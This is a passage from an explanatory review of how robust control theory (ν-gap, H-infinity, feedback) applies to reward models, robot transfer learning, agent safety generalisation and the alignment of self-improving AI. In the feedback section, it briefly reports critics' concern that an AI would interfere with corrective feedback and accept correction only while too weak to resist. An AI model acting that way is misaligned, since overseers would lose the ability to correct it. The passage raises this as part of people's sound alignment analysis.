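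A developer could use PoEM to inspect the likely results of a reward model before training on it. But PoEM also relies on a sample, so an overrated answer that is missing from the sample cannot affect the prediction. In the bomb example, a sample of 500 answers to the prompt would miss the rare harmful style about 60% of the time.

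## Direct attempts to bring robust control into machine learning and alignment

Gleave et al. and Skalse et al. built their reward distances without using control theory. Other researchers borrow from it explicitly, but to very different degrees. Roboticists have used the formula behind the ν-gap, a study of AI agents uses H-infinity control as a model of safety, and some alignment researchers take only the general idea of feedback.

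### Choosing which robot to learn from

A drone following a given path lags slightly behind it. Engineers can compensate by training a neural network to alter the path before the drone's controller receives it, so that the drone flies the path they wanted. They call this network an inverse model because it reverses the drone's response. *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots* (Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig, 2020) is about how to choose which other drone's inverse model a new drone should borrow.

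The new drone was a 36-gram quadrotor. The five possible sources of a borrowed model were a slightly lighter drone of the same type, a simulator of that type, two drones about fourteen times as heavy, and a simulator of one of those. Sorocky and colleagues flew each drone back and forth at several frequencies, with its own controller running, and calculated ψ, the ν-gap's distance at a single frequency. They used the largest ψ between 0.1 and 5.4 radians per second as the distance between two drones. The new drone then flew 15 hand-drawn paths with each borrowed model, while a second model corrected the borrowed one using the latest 50 measurements.

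| Source of the inverse model | Distance from the new drone | Reduction in tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Same type, lighter | 0.07 | 67% |
| Simulator of the same type | 0.19 | 66% |
| Heavy drone A | 0.44 | 58% |
| Simulator of heavy drone A | 0.48 | 52% |
| Heavy drone B | 0.52 | 12% |

The distance ranked all five sources correctly, and the error with the closest source was 62% lower than with the farthest. But Sorocky and colleagues had no threshold distance below which borrowing from a source is sure to help. The stability margin does not provide one, because the inverse model sits in front of the drone's control loop and does not add a new feedback loop around it.

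Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020), in *To Share or Not to Share?*, derived a different kind of guarantee. Let G_t be the response of the new drone with its controller, and G_s that of the source drone. A perfect inverse model of the source multiplies the desired path by 1/G_s, so the new drone's relative error at each frequency is |G_t/G_s − 1|. The largest value over all frequencies bounds the total error. If this bound is below the new drone's error without an inverse model, borrowing the source's inverse model must reduce the error.

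Unlike the ν-gap, this bound depends on which drone is the source. Suppose the new drone and the source have responses 1/(τ_t s + 1) and 1/(τ_s s + 1), where τ_t and τ_s are their time constants. Borrowing multiplies the error by |1 − τ_s/τ_t|, so it helps only if τ_s is less than twice τ_t. A drone that borrows from one ten times as fast reduces its error by 10%. If the fast drone borrows from the slow one instead, its error becomes nine times as large, because the slow drone's inverse model exaggerates the path to compensate for its slow response, and the fast drone follows that exaggerated path.

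The ν-gap is 0.58 in both directions. For two systems of this form, it equals (r − 1)/(√2(r + 1)), where r is the larger time constant divided by the smaller. Both systems benefit from borrowing when the gap is below 0.24, its value at r = 2. Above that, only the slower system benefits.

In flight tests without the online correction, the bound guaranteed that the two similar sources would help, and they reduced the error by an average of 74%. Estimating the bounds took 209 seconds of flight data from the new drone, about half of what training its own inverse model would need. The bound gave no guarantee for the other three sources. Sorocky and colleagues report that these sources made tracking worse, and their results show this in 12 of 15 flights. The same three had reduced the average error in the earlier experiment, probably because the online correction compensated for much of the mismatch.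 The asymmetry also appeared in flight. In one test, transfer from heavy drone B to the small drone raised the small drone's error by 13%, while transfer in the other direction lowered the heavy drone's error by 9%.

When the learned component is the controller, the system can again become unstable, but the usual margin is hard to obtain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) trained a neural-network controller on a stable plant without delay. It then tested the network on that plant with various delays and on an unstable version made by reversing the sign of the plant's pole, the same change that turns P₁ into P₃. With a delay of 10 seconds, the ν-gap from the training plant was 0.21 for the stable version and 0.49 for the unstable one, and the network did worse on the unstable one.

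Wafi warns that the ν-gap alone does not predict how well the network will track. The formula for the stability margin requires a linear controller, so an engineer can at most apply it to a linear approximation of the network near an equilibrium. Adding a predictor to compensate for the delay greatly improved the results on the unstable plant, although the ν-gap between the plants did not change.

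### Learning a safe controller from a task description

AI agents often learn to carry out tasks they did not see in training, but fail to carry them out safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safety may be harder to generalise by its nature, and use a linear plant as their model:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,

where w is a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q, and the cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with R the same for all tasks. The ordinary controller for a task is the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises the expected cost. The safe controller is the H-infinity controller, which minimises the cost under the worst disturbance of limited total energy.

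Each kind of controller defines a map from Q to the best gain. An agent that imitates a teacher on some tasks has to guess the map's values for the rest. Slutzky and colleagues measure the difficulty by the map's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in the gain to the change in Q. They prove that

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(ordinary).

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the plant can multiply a deviation in one step without control. The number α, between 0 and 1, is largest when deviations persist longest in the direction where control is strongest and least penalized. The coefficient can be arbitrarily large when ‖A‖ is small.

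The assumptions are restrictive. The matrices must be symmetric and commute. If Q has a matching form, the plant then splits into separate one-state plants. The proof also requires ‖A‖ to be below 1/(1 + √2(1 + ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)), which is never more than 0.42. Without control, any deviation must therefore shrink by at least 58% at each step, so the theorem does not cover unstable plants, where a bad controller does the most harm. As Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge, the coefficient can be below 1, in which case the theorem does not show that safety is harder.

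A plant with one state shows that the conclusion also holds outside the theorem's conditions. Let x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t + w_t, with a between 0 and 1, cost qx² + u² and controller u = −kx. For gains up to a, the worst disturbance is a slow, steady push, which produces a cost of (q + k²)/(1 − a + k)² per unit of disturbance energy. The safe gain, which minimises this cost, is k = q/(1 − a) until it reaches a, where it stays for all larger q. It therefore rises with q at a rate of 1/(1 − a) before levelling off. The regulator's gain rises fastest near q = 0, at a rate of a/(1 − a²). The safe gain's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 + 1/a times the regulator's, which is always more than double.

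| a | Ratio guaranteed by the theorem | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | Theorem does not apply | 2.1 |

This agrees with the numerical estimates of Slutzky and colleagues, who found a ratio above 1 even where their assumptions failed. But the example casts doubt on the Lipschitz constant as a measure of difficulty. The safe gain follows a straight line up to a ceiling, which is about as easy to learn as any function, while the regulator's gain follows a curve. An engineer would not learn either map from examples anyway, because standard software calculates the controller for any new Q.

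The experiments compare agents that imitated a safe teacher with agents whose teacher ignored safety. The first setting is the linear plant. In the second, a neural network flies a simulated drone to a given point while avoiding forbidden zones or resisting gusts. In the third, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters handles customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table gives the imitation error, which is how far the agent's actions differ from the teacher's. The scale of this error differs between settings.

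| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear plant | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Drone | Safe, forbidden zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| Drone | Safe, gusts | 0.7 | 194 |
| Drone | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In every setting, the safe teacher was harder to imitate on new tasks, but the ratio of the errors fell from over 100 for the linear plant to 6 or 8 for the drone and 1.5 for the language model. Imitation error also does not count harmful actions, so an agent may differ from its teacher in ways that don't matter.

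Nothing in the browser corresponds to Q or to a gain, so the theorem supports the claim about language-model agents only by analogy. The direct evidence is the last pair of rows, from one small model. Slutzky and colleagues also note that they studied only imitation, and an agent that learns by acting and seeing the results might generalise differently.

### Steering self-improvement by feedback

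Some proposals use control theory's idea of feedback but none of its theorems. *Out of Control: Why Alignment Needs Formal Control Theory* (2025) is one example. Other alignment researchers apply the idea to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build or retrain better versions of themselves. They object to the assumption that developers must get an AI's values exactly right before this process begins. Their analogy is a rocket to Mars, which would miss if engineers calculated its launch angle precisely but never steered it afterwards. Spacecraft arrive because engineers measure and correct their course on the way.

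On this view, developers should start with a reasonably well-aligned model and correct it after every round of improvement. The sensors would be behavioural tests and methods for reading the network's internals, and the actuators would be further training and direct changes to its activations. The controller could be far simpler than the AI, just as a thermostat is far simpler than the flow of heat through a house. Developers could also pause the AI between rounds, which would avoid the kind of delay that makes the loop around P₂ unstable.

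The most serious objection is that nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from the target, or even define the target precisely, and feedback cannot correct an error that the sensor does not detect. Cruise control, for example, compensates for hills and for an inexact model of the car, but not for an error in the speedometer. If the speedometer reads 2 m/s too low, the car from the opening example settles 1.9 m/s faster than it otherwise would, and a higher gain brings this error closer to 2 m/s.

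Developers with a reliable measure to train on could still need control theory, although some critics claim otherwise. Training is a series of corrections, and such a series can diverge even when each step is the best available, as sometimes happened in iterated identification and control design.

Critics also doubt that small corrections have small effects. In the two-state environment, a tiny change in the proxy reward can switch the optimal policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) studies this instability in language models and argues that it limits how reliable alignment can be. A KL penalty makes the switch gradual, but it can still be steep. With β = 0.01 and two answers that were equally likely before training, changing one answer's reward advantage from −0.025 to 0.025 raises its probability from 8% to 92%. The case for feedback relies partly on linear approximations working near a good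 starting point, and here they work only for very small changes. There are also no known equations for self-improvement comparable to the equations of motion that rocket engineers use.

Finally, control theory takes the goal as given. A driver chooses the speed, but people do not fully know what they will want from AI in circumstances they have never faced. Developers could treat new information about people's wishes as part of the feedback. However, unlike a car, an AI that maximises its current estimate of the reward has a reason to interfere with this feedback, because a revised estimate would lead it to do things that its current estimate scores badly. Some critics therefore expect a misaligned AI to accept correction only while it is too weak to resist.

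### Looking for a gap metric between objectives

A search in December 2026 found no gap-type distance between reward or preference models with a corresponding stability margin. The search consisted of a few queries to one archive of research papers and did not cover forums, so such a distance may exist.

The closest result concerns linear-quadratic tasks that can differ in both plant and cost. In *Policy Gradient Bounds in Multitask LQR*, Stamouli, Toso and colleagues (2025) point out that the gap metric ignores objectives. They compare two tasks by how differently their costs change when the same controller is adjusted slightly. Their measure is an upper bound on this difference, and they use it to bound how much worse a shared controller does on each task than that task's own best controller.

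In one example, six inverted pendulums have different lengths, masses and cost weights. A single controller trained on all six had an excess cost below 0.15 on each. An earlier measure, which compares the tasks' parameters directly and ignores the closed loop, had a value of 2.3 million. *Multitask LQG Control* (2026) extends the approach to plants whose state the controller cannot fully observe. But the closed-loop measure depends on the controller, so it does not give a single distance for each pair of tasks. Its formula can also give a positive value for two identical tasks when the controller is not optimal for them, whereas a pseudometric would give zero.

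Slutzky and colleagues provide another piece of such a theory. On the way to their theorem, they prove that the regulator's gain changes by at most L times the change in Q, with

L = 2‖A‖‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖(1 + 2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖),

under the same limit on ‖A‖. The ν-gap between two constant gains is never larger than the difference between them, and an engineer can subtract a controller error from the stability margin just like a plant error. Together these facts give

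b(P, K₂) ≥ b(P, K₁) − L‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

where K₁ and K₂ are the best gains for the costs Q₁ and Q₂. For the one-state plant with a = 0.2 and q = 1, the margin is 0.70 and L is 1.2. An engineer who designs for q = 0.9 by mistake therefore keeps a margin of at least 0.58, though the actual margin hardly changes.

This inequality bounds how much tolerance for errors in the plant is lost because of an error in the objective. It holds only if the best controller changes gradually with the objective. If the environment has finitely many states and actions and the policy is not penalized, generally no finite L satisfies the inequality, because a small change in the objective can change the optimal policy abruptly.
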